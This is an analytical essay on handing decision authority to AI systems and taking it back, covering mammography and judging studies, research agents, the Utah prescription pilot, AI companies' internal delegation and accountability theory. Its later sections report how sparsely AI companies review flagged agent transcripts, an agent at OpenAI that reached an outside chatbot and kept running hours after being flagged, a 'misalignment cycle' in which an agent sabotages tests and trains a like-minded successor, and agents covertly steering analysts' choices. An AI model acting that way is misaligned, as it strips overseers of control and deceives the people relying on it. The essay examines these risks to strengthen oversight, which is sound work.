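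The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, but it is harder to say how much women benefited. The figures in the table imply that screening with AI found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and screening without it found 5.0. That is a difference of 1.4 per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Doctors would presumably have found some of the other extra cancers at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have caused harm. Counting interval cancers doesn't show how many cancers belong to each of these two groups, and it doesn't measure deaths.

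The result is good evidence for this division of work, since the radiologists missed no more cancers than the trial allowed and had less reading to do. It isn't evidence for letting the AI decide alone, because radiologists read every mammogram. The AI still had some authority, because if it gave a cancer a low score, only one radiologist had a chance to notice it.

### Language models and federal judges

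Anyone who compares judges with AI first has to choose a standard for what counts as a correct ruling, because later events may never show whether a ruling on a point of law was right or wrong. A missed cancer, by contrast, usually comes to light eventually.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment on GPT-4o that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experimenters varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o, like students in the earlier experiment, was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Changing GPT-4o's instructions did not make it decide more like the judges.

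This experiment doesn't show who was more competent, because people disagree about whether a judge should be moved by sympathy. Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, used questions with an official answer. It compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a hypothetical car accident case in which the court had to choose which state's law applied. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and GPT-4.1 scored 50%.

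A French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, helps in interpreting those percentages. The experiment used eight versions of the case, which varied the state where the court sat, the place of the accident and the more sympathetic party. With 61 judges, each version had only seven or eight. In two versions every judge followed the law, which would be unlikely if they had been guessing. Results from eight versions of one dispute are weak evidence of a model's competence on other legal questions.

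The official answer is also less certain in some versions than in others. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute applies. Klerman and Spamann, who designed the original experiment, assumed that this was the state where both parties lived. A judge in the South Dakota versions could therefore be marked wrong for reading the standard differently than they did. This doesn't explain all the judges' mistakes, since they also made some under the Wyoming rule.

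Posner does not conclude that models should replace judges. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which he noted that law students, like the models, apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran regard judges' apparent weakness in following strict rules as a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad result. Posner also doubts that models can learn to do this from their training data, because published opinions give the official reasons for a decision, which may not be the judge's actual reasons.

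A supporter of the competence rule could reply that the test left out part of the job. If good judging includes knowing when to depart from a rule, the testers should add cases in which the rule produces an obvious injustice and agree beforehand on what a good judge would do. That would be fairer to the judges, but the testers would have to agree on what counts as an injustice. Some critics would reject any such test. *Chief Justice Robots* proposed assessing AI judges by their opinions alone, but *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that fluent text is misleading and that a legitimate act of legal interpretation requires more than words on a page.

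### Agents that do research

The legal experiments used short questions that specified what the model had to decide. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on work in which they had to work out much of what needed deciding themselves. The researchers used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Since the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

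Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, the open web and paid access to graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents also seem to have been honest about their results. Kirgis et al. found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents dropped attractive claims that their experiments didn't support.

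The agents failed at deciding what to do next. They began with reasonable ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful ones existed, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a lack of money doesn't explain the result.

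The agents also handled advice badly. Kirgis and colleagues told them to send their drafts to several AI reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents treated all the comments as about equally important, and mostly responded by adding caveats when they needed to change their data or methods. When one lenient reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, they gave its opinion too much weight. Over-reliance and under-reliance can therefore occur even when no person is involved.

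Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked as perceptive as the AI reviewers did. Someone would have to test the AI reviewers on good papers too before giving them the authority to stop a project.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on the question, so the study doesn't compare agents with researchers who had the same six days. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first setup is less likely to have caused them. They plan further tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

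"AI research" seems too broad a class of decisions for the competence rule. On this evidence, a laboratory could let agents make the engineering decisions and have researchers decide which questions to pursue and when the evidence is good enough. It should keep testing that division, because agents may soon be able to make the researchers' decisions too.

### Real decisions and test answers

The MASAI trial and the bail studies followed decisions that affected people's lives. A radiologist's mistake could leave a woman's cancer untreated, and a judge's could keep someone in jail unnecessarily. In Posner and Saran's experiments, by contrast, nobody won or lost a case. Most of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis used materials and platforms the researchers had made themselves, and in the hotel study a mistake meant only misjudging a review. Kirgis and colleagues used real research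 questions, but nobody had to rely on the agents' papers.

A tester can give every decider the same case and see every answer, which no bail study can do. But a judge answering a hypothetical question has no election to worry about, and elections changed how real judges used their algorithm. A test can also miss what happens after months of routine use, when people may have stopped checking advice that is nearly always right.

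The studies of real decisions tested AI only as an adviser or a sorter of cases, because radiologists still made the diagnosis in the MASAI trial and judges still decided on bail. How well the bail algorithm would have done if it had made the decisions itself is partly an estimate. The language models did decide alone, but only in invented cases. An organisation that wants an AI system to make real decisions alone may therefore have to collect much of the evidence itself, starting with decisions where mistakes would do little harm.

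## Handing authority over in stages and taking it back

An organisation can hand authority over to an AI system in stages, giving it more only if the results so far justify it. Letting the system take over a whole class of real decisions at once is a risky way to find out how well it makes them.

### Five stages of a transfer

At the benefits office, staff get 5% of claims wrong, and the AI system gets 3% wrong in tests. The office could proceed like this:

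| Stage | What opens the next stage | What sends the office back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system decides unseen while staff decide as usual | Its mistakes do less damage than the staff's on the same claims | It has no authority to lose yet |
| 2. The system advises and staff decide | It is right in most disagreements with staff | Staff do worse with its advice than without it |
| 3. The system decides and staff review every case | Reviewers find few mistakes, and catch most of those that testers plant | It makes more mistakes than the staff did, or acts outside its class |
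| 4. The system decides and staff review a random sample | The error rate stays low when claims and rules change | Mistakes in the sample exceed a limit set in advance |
| 5. The system decides alone | | Successful appeals rise, the law changes, or the developer replaces the model |

In the first stage, the office needs an independent check of which answers are right, because agreement with the staff is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose every claim gets a yes or a no, and the system's mistakes are independent of the staff's. A system that is right 97% of the time would then agree with staff who are right 95% of the time on only 92.3% of claims. A system that copied every staff mistake would agree with the staff on every claim but be no more accurate than they are.

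In the third stage, a low count of mistakes may mean that the system is good or that the reviewers have stopped looking, so testers should plant mistakes to check whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer still has formal authority if she must approve each decision before it takes effect. If she checks afterwards, the system has that authority, and a claimant may miss a month's rent before the reviewer corrects a mistake.

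Checking a sample takes less staff time than full review but is slower to reveal a problem. Suppose staff check 400 random decisions a month out of about 8,300, and the office takes the claims back if they find 20 or more mistakes. At the usual 3% error rate they would expect 12 mistakes, and would find 20 or more by chance about one month in 50. If the error rate doubled, they would expect 24 and would have about a four in five chance of finding at least 20 in the first month. By then the office would have sent out some 250 extra wrong decisions. That may be tolerable for benefits, where people can appeal, but not where a wrong decision can kill someone.

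### Self-driving vehicles in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for the large step from a person driving to a vehicle driving itself. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that a vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. The Secretary of State applies the test using a statement of safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for Britain's roads to be safer with them than without them.

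"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than "average". Suppose average drivers injure someone once every million miles, careful and competent drivers once every two million, and a new vehicle once every 1.5 million. The vehicle falls short of the "careful and competent" standard, but it would prevent injuries wherever it replaced an average driver, so under the competence rule it should replace that driver. But the government can't easily make sure that only average or bad drivers switch, and a careful driver who switched would increase the risk of injury.

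While a vehicle is driving itself, the Automated Vehicles Act removes legal responsibility for the driving from the person in the driving seat. That person then has less reason to watch the road, so other safeguards are needed. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on safety* describes monitoring of vehicles in use and a strict duty to disclose safety data, with criminal penalties for breaching that duty. Without such data, regulators would have little basis for withdrawing a vehicle's authority to drive itself.

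The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but the transfer it provides for has not begun. The government published draft safety principles on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a public consultation. According to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, they draw on five aspects of careful and competent driving: control of the vehicle, response to hazards, obedience to traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adaptation to road conditions. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September 2026 as the closing date for comments and the second half of 2027 as the expected date of full implementation, including authorisations.

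### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further with a narrower class of decisions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so a company can test an AI system. In October 2025, it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose system renews prescriptions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug and it is on a list of 192 drugs. The system may not start or change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

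A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks a prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a doctor, and the patient or her pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

The agreement has three phases, which resemble the benefits office's last three working arrangements with human review:

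- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement sets one total of 250 patients for the first phase, but Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* both say, citing Politico, that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The difference matters because the list has nine classes, and the class that prevents blood clots has only five drugs. If patients asked for every drug equally often, 250 requests would include six or seven for that class, too few to judge whether the system handles blood thinners safely.

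The agreement also lists what the parties will measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but doesn't specify what result is good enough. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the system must show "consistent safety" before each new phase. Officials therefore have to judge what counts as consistent after seeing the results. The terms for reversal are simpler, since either the office or Doctronic may end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

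### What the Utah results measure

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when doctors still reviewed everything. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Doctors thought 69% of the system's refusals were right and the other 31% were too cautious.

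At those rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of these, and about 22 would get neither doctor's approval. If the figures for refusals apply to all 280 refused requests, about 87 patients would have had to see a doctor unnecessarily. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That would spare some of the 87 patients a visit, but it could also add to the 22 renewals that neither doctor would approve, and the changed system would need a new test.

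Doctronic publicly claims 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). If the 97% comes from the five-month results, it is generous, because a second doctor could change a disagreement to an agreement but not the reverse. The doctors also worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review, which should be more informative, especially if it tracks patients' outcomes.

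The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that no serious harm had come to light after about three months, but outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The pilot has progressed more slowly than the plan suggests and was still in its first phase after seven months. Nonalgorithmic, citing data from the radio station KUER, reports that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600. It would help to know what happened to the rest. If the system referred patients who needed a doctor, it protected them, but if people gave up at the identity check, it failed to provide the convenience that justified the pilot.

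### Doctors' objections to the pilot

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

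In its proposal to the state, Doctronic describes ordinary practice differently, saying that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both descriptions could be accurate, because doctors may often handle refills differently from how they should. The competence rule compares the system with the care patients would otherwise get, and neither the board's letter nor the agreement rates measure that. A trial could assign some patients to the system and others to their usual clinic, then count side effects, missed doses and outdated prescriptions.

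The state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for the first phase, but it can't be used for the later ones. It also doesn't address the complaint about who was supervising. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme.

The state did make some concessions. It set up a working group with the board and, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), dropped two drugs from the list. Shrinking the class in this way takes back some authority without ending the whole arrangement. In a later pilot, an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels. The company met the board beforehand, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Doctors check prescriptions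 in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards, in weekly reviews, for the next 400. They then check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

### Delegation inside AI companies

AI companies are handing much of their own research to AI agents without a public agreement like Utah's. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides this delegation into execution, review and decision-making. Most of its figures come from the companies' voluntary disclosures.

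| Part of the work | What the companies' figures show |
|---|---|
| Execution | Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. |
| Review | People review 0.001–0.01% of coding agents' activity at OpenAI. At Anthropic, they review about 50 transcripts a week out of roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag. |
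| Decision-making | People still set the higher-level direction and make consequential go/no-go decisions. |

Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read at most about one in a million. This figure covers dedicated safety review on the company's most-used internal platform. Staff who supervise agents presumably also look at other parts of the agents' work.

How transcripts are selected for review is more worrying than the low percentage reviewed. Utah's third phase relies on random sampling, which can reveal any kind of mistake at a known rate. But reviewers who see only what a monitor has flagged learn nothing about what it missed. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden vulnerability, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security similarly projects images of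 fake weapons onto X-ray screens.

Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic defines an AI as leading when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the results. Anthropic also says that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured.

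The Apollo report's opening summary nonetheless presents the 26% as evidence that companies increasingly hand safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents. Its detailed findings don't support this. According to them, decision-making is the least advanced of the three parts, and people still control consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. On the benefits office's scale, work that Claude leads is somewhere between the second and third stages.

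People may keep formal control over decisions but lose real authority over them. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing for this by giving managers some deliberately flawed proposals and measuring how many the managers reject. In one trial they cite, people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to publish a list of decisions that people would keep, however well an AI system might make them. Anthropic is considering human approval for certain decisions but has not said which.

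### Stopping a system in time

Taking authority back requires someone to notice a problem, decide to act and make the system stop, and each step takes time. In September 2026, an agent at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

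Faster detection would have saved at most 15 minutes. The organisation therefore needs to rehearse the whole reversal, including who may order a stop without asking anyone else. How fast the reversal must be depends on what the system can do before it is stopped. A two-hour delay in Utah might mean a few questionable prescription renewals, which a pharmacist could still hold back. An agent with access to other companies' computers can do much more damage in the same time.

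An automatic stop would be faster, but it would interrupt harmless work whenever the monitor raised a false alarm. One compromise is to let the monitor pause a system immediately and have a person decide whether to end the run. The pause does little harm if someone reviews it promptly.

### Why organisations struggle to take decisions back

Taking authority back also requires staff who can do the work, and they may have lost the skill. Suppose the benefits staff stop deciding claims for several years, and their error rate rises from 5% to 8%. If a new law then raises the system's error rate from 3% to 6%, the system makes more errors than the staff used to make but fewer than they would make now. Under the competence rule, the system would stay in charge, and claimants would get worse decisions than they did before the office bought it.

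The office can guard against this by letting staff decide a random 10% of claims. With 100,000 claims a year, this leads to 200 extra mistakes a year while the system is working well. If the office had to withdraw the system for a year, practised staff would make 3,000 fewer mistakes than unpractised ones. On average, the practice prevents more mistakes than it causes if the chance of a withdrawal is above about 1 in 15 a year, assuming that 10% of claims is enough to keep everyone's skill up. It also lets the office keep comparing the staff with the system, although the extra mistakes fall on the people whose claims go to staff.

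In AI research, people may lose their understanding of the work before anyone measures a decline in skill. Pistillo and colleagues quote one company's admission that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Someone who doesn't understand the code can still switch off the agent that wrote it, but can't easily continue its work.

Having enough people matters as much as their skill. An office that kept only enough staff to handle a tenth of its claims would face a huge backlog as soon as it withdrew the system. Supervisors can also be too few. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose reviewers handle 50 a week, which would take 100 weeks to clear. They accept that a company could speed up in an emergency, though perhaps not by enough. Utah's pilot is easier to reverse because patients' own doctors are still available and Doctronic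 handles only a small number of renewals.

Competition makes companies reluctant to restore human control even when they could. As agents speed up the rest of the work, human steps take up a larger share of the total time. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so removing all the waiting could make a session up to five times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up less, because many sessions run at once and experiments need scarce computing power. But a company that put people back into the process would still slow down while its rivals didn't, and it might fear that those rivals would use their lead to build even better systems.

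A company in this position could sincerely believe that everyone should slow down and still refuse to go first. A shared rule would make it easier for companies to take authority back, provided outsiders could check who was following it. Pistillo and colleagues propose that the US government set a standard for reporting how much review and decision-making companies have handed over. Reporting wouldn't remove the pressure, but without it no company could tell whether its rivals were also keeping people in charge.

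### Power that nobody can take back

Some transfers of authority would remove the ability to reverse them. For example, an agent might gain control over its own monitoring, or over the training and testing of the model that replaces it. Pistillo and colleagues call the danger in the second case a "misalignment cycle", in which an agent with harmful goals trains a more capable successor to share those goals and sabotages the tests that would reveal them.

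A good test score is a weak reason to take that risk. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a system will prevent 2,000 mistakes a year and a 5% chance that a hidden fault will make it cause 20,000. A permanent transfer would still prevent 900 mistakes a year on average. If the organisation can discover the fault and withdraw the system after a year, the average rises to 1,900 from then on. It is better to use the system and keep the power to withdraw it, as long as keeping that power causes fewer than 1,000 extra mistakes a year.

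In practice, nobody knows that the chance of a hidden fault is 5%. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned. If tests miss such a fault, the organisation will learn about it only from the system's later behaviour, which will help only if the organisation can still act on what it learns.

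People may misuse the power to withdraw authority. After one widely reported mistake, a minister might return a whole class of decisions to staff who make twice as many mistakes. This risk is a good reason to make withdrawal harder, for example by requiring a published comparison of error rates before a permanent change, but it doesn't justify making the grant of authority permanent. An emergency pause could remain available while the comparison is prepared.

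People can keep the power to withdraw authority without being able to override each decision. In collision avoidance, the machine's authority is nearly absolute for half a minute, but regulators can still change the rule afterwards.

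## The objection from accountability

Withdrawing an AI system's authority protects the people it would have harmed next, but it does nothing for those it has already harmed. Suppose the benefits office's system wrongly stops a woman's payments and she loses her home. She may want to know why it happened, to put her case to someone who has to listen, and to see someone pay for the mistake. Critics of the competence rule argue that a machine can't give her this:

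1. Anyone with authority over others must be able to explain a decision, answer for it and bear the consequences if it was wrong.
2. An AI system can't do all three.
3. An AI system should therefore not have authority over people, however accurate it is.

A defender of the competence rule can ask whether the first premise requires that the decider itself answer for the decision, or only that somebody answer for it.

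### Bovens's three parts of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. This relationship has three parts. The actor must explain and justify its conduct (information), the forum can question the actor (debate), and the forum can pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences.

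On this view, publishing information is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine it. The consequences don't have to be formal penalties. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone, but they can be very effective in getting people redress. But if no consequences are possible, the actor is only volunteering information.

| | Information | Debate | Judgement with consequences |
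|---|---|---|---|
| Human official | Can give her reasons, though she may be wrong about them | Must appear if a court or inquiry summons her | Can lose her job, her reputation or her liberty |
| Company | Can supply records and its staff's accounts | Sends managers or lawyers to answer | Can lose money or a licence, but can't go to prison |
| AI system | Can supply logs and an explanation, which may not match what caused the decision | Can reply to questions if its operator gives the forum access | Its operator can retrain it or switch it off, but it has no money or career to lose |

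People explain themselves less reliably than the table might suggest. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted they had relied on the property's features and their own judgement. An official can likewise give a sincere but false explanation, so unreliable explanations are not unique to AI systems.

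Humans and AI systems differ most clearly in the consequences they can face for mistakes. Retraining a system may prevent its next mistake, but it is hard to see retraining as a penalty unless the system has interests of its own.

A company has no feelings either, yet courts hold companies accountable, and Bovens expressly allows the actor to be an organisation. A critic can reply that people own and run companies, so someone eventually bears the cost of a fine. But people also own and run AI systems, so the dispute is then about whether those people can fairly answer for what a system decides.

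### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes they can't. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A learning system follows rules that it acquired from data or experience. Its makers did not write these rules, and its operators often can't inspect them.
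3. Neither the makers nor the operators could have predicted or prevented some of its harmful decisions.
4. The system itself can't be responsible.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for those decisions.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined a weapon that chooses to bomb soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose the wrong target. The officer who sent it out did not choose this target. Punishing the machine makes no sense if it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

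The same worry now applies to ordinary work. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports a warning that heavy reliance on AI agents may leave no human clearly responsible when errors or fabricated information cause harm, particularly in medicine.

One reply is that the law can make someone liable without proof of fault. A legislature could require the benefits office to compensate every claimant whom its system wrongly refuses, even if nobody was careless. The woman who lost her home would then receive money, but she would still have no one to blame.

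A responsibility gap can also lead an organisation to choose the less competent decider. Suppose each mistake costs £500 in compensation. If the office pays for every mistake, the staff's 5,000 cost it £2.5 million a year and the system's 3,000 cost it £1.5 million, so it has a reason to choose the more accurate decider. But suppose the office pays only when a person was careless, which is true of half the staff's mistakes and none of the system's. It then pays £1.25 million for the staff's mistakes and nothing for the system's, even if the system makes twice as many mistakes as the staff.

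A second reply is that the people who deploy a system do have the knowledge they need. The office can't predict which claims its system will get wrong, but it knows from testing to expect errors in about 3% of them, and it chose to accept that risk. It can answer for that choice as a health ministry answers for a vaccine with rare side effects. This reply covers only risks that someone could have discovered. If the system fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, there may be nobody to blame, but the same is true of many accidents that involve no software.

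Organisations also produced responsibility gaps long before machines could learn. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands". Many officials work on a policy, and those who shaped it often leave before anyone sees that it doesn't work. One solution is to hold the organisation accountable for the result without working out which official did what. Another is to start at the top, with a minister who answers in public for what thousands of subordinates do. In both cases, the party that answers may not have made the decision.

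Those solutions have limits. Most European countries give public bodies some immunity from criminal prosecution, and punishing a minister for a clerk's mistake can be unfair. But if people accept such arrangements for large human organisations, they need a further reason to reject them for AI systems. One possible reason is that an investigator can usually find someone in a ministry who knew what was happening, whereas with a learning system there may be no such person.

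### Why a simple tool can be less accountable than a complex one

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses Bovens's three parts of accountability to assess how governments oversee AI. It rates accountability as "strained" for the tools American courts use to predict reoffending and "strong" for AI medical devices.

COMPAS, the best-known sentencing tool, is a fairly simple statistical model, and Rost cites a study in which it did only marginally better than untrained volunteers. An expert could understand it, but its maker keeps the method a trade secret. When it makes a mistake, neither the maker nor the court system has to justify itself before any regular forum, and nobody systematically collects reports of errors. There are sometimes consequences, since some jurisdictions have restricted or dropped such tools after criticism.

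Many medical devices use more complex software, but their makers must submit evidence to the Food and Drug Administration before selling them. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of harmful events, and can order a recall or withdraw its authorisation. It had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025.

The ratings are one person's judgement, but the comparison is good evidence that institutions can make a large difference to accountability. The law requires the maker, rather than the device itself, to answer for what the device does. That arrangement may be harder to maintain for more capable systems. Rost argues that disclosure loses much of its value if a system can recognise and game its own evaluation.

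### Meaningful human control

The usual remedy, which some laws require, is to have a person approve the machine's decisions. But being able to press an approval button isn't enough to make that person responsible. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, and United Nations talks took it up the following year.

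The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in 2018. They drew on a theory that people are morally responsible for an action if the process that produced it is their own and responds to reasons. For a machine, this means that its behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and that at least one of those people must understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

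Neither condition requires anyone to approve each decision. A pilot who follows a collision-avoidance advisory may have little control over it, but the engineers and regulators behind the system could still satisfy both conditions. By contrast, suppose a clerk approves 240 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day, and her name is on every letter. She has two minutes for each decision. If she sees only the system's answer and can't look at the claimant's records, she satisfies neither condition.

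Liu and Xu acknowledge that meaningful control has no agreed definition, and that the United States has criticised the idea as subjective and ambiguous. This vagueness makes it easy for an organisation to claim to have it. A more useful standard would require the organisation to show that its reviewers have the time, information and power to refuse, and that they do refuse when they should.

### The moral crumple zone

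A reviewer without real control may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". In her account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

A crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide blame. An Uber test car driven by software hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named her distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and poor supervision of drivers. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

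The driver bore some responsibility, since she could have braked if she had been paying attention. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, watching a machine that rarely needs help, and had done little to make sure she was watching. A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each could have done to prevent the crash, and Uber could have done a great deal.

Moral crumple zones are a particular problem for the competence rule. If managers can rely on a reviewer to take the blame, they have less reason to find out how accurate the system is or whether she can catch its mistakes.

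### Sign-off without scrutiny

Even an expert with enough time may adopt a machine's judgement without noticing. Fifty professional analysts chose their AI agent's secretly favoured option 86% of the time in a trial that Anthropic researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin published as *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026).

According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the analysts had to decide whether a fictional farm advice programme was worth expanding. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options, and the researchers randomly picked which one the agent favoured. Without the agent's influence, the analysts would have matched its preference about half the time. The 86% match rate therefore implies that in at least 72% of the choices, the analyst would have chosen differently if the agent had favoured the other option. Analysts who had already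 stated a preference changed their minds in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed.

The analysts' explanations matter even more for accountability. Afterwards, 77% of them used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. A court or manager asking these analysts to justify their choices would have heard the agent's reasons presented as the analysts' own. All three of Bovens's parts could appear to work while the forum questioned someone who had not really made the decision.

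Both options in the trial were defensible each time, so an analyst lost little by agreeing, and the results don't show that people will approve anything. The researchers had also deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. The agents had much less influence on the final recommendation, where 54% supported expansion when the agent favoured it and 36% when it did not. The agents' help didn't necessarily make the work worse, either. Three of the 50 analysts made serious errors of method, compared with six of 11 who worked without an agent, although those 11 had less experience on average.

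Skill does not reliably protect people from performing worse with an automated aid. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used one.

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting mistakes, as the benefits office would in its third stage. According to Pistillo and colleagues, American medical laboratories must process samples whose results only the regulator knows, or face sanctions. The researchers found no comparable public test of the people who review AI agents' work at the leading AI companies. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Until a company has results from such a test, it has little basis for saying that the person who signs is in control.

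### Robodebt

Two government scandals show what can happen when officials are nominally in charge of an automated process. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to recover supposed welfare overpayments. A Royal Commission reported on it in July 2023.

Robodebt took a person's yearly income from tax records and often spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. But benefits depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. Averaging assigned her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000. Staff had previously checked such differences with employers. Under Robodebt, the claimant had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

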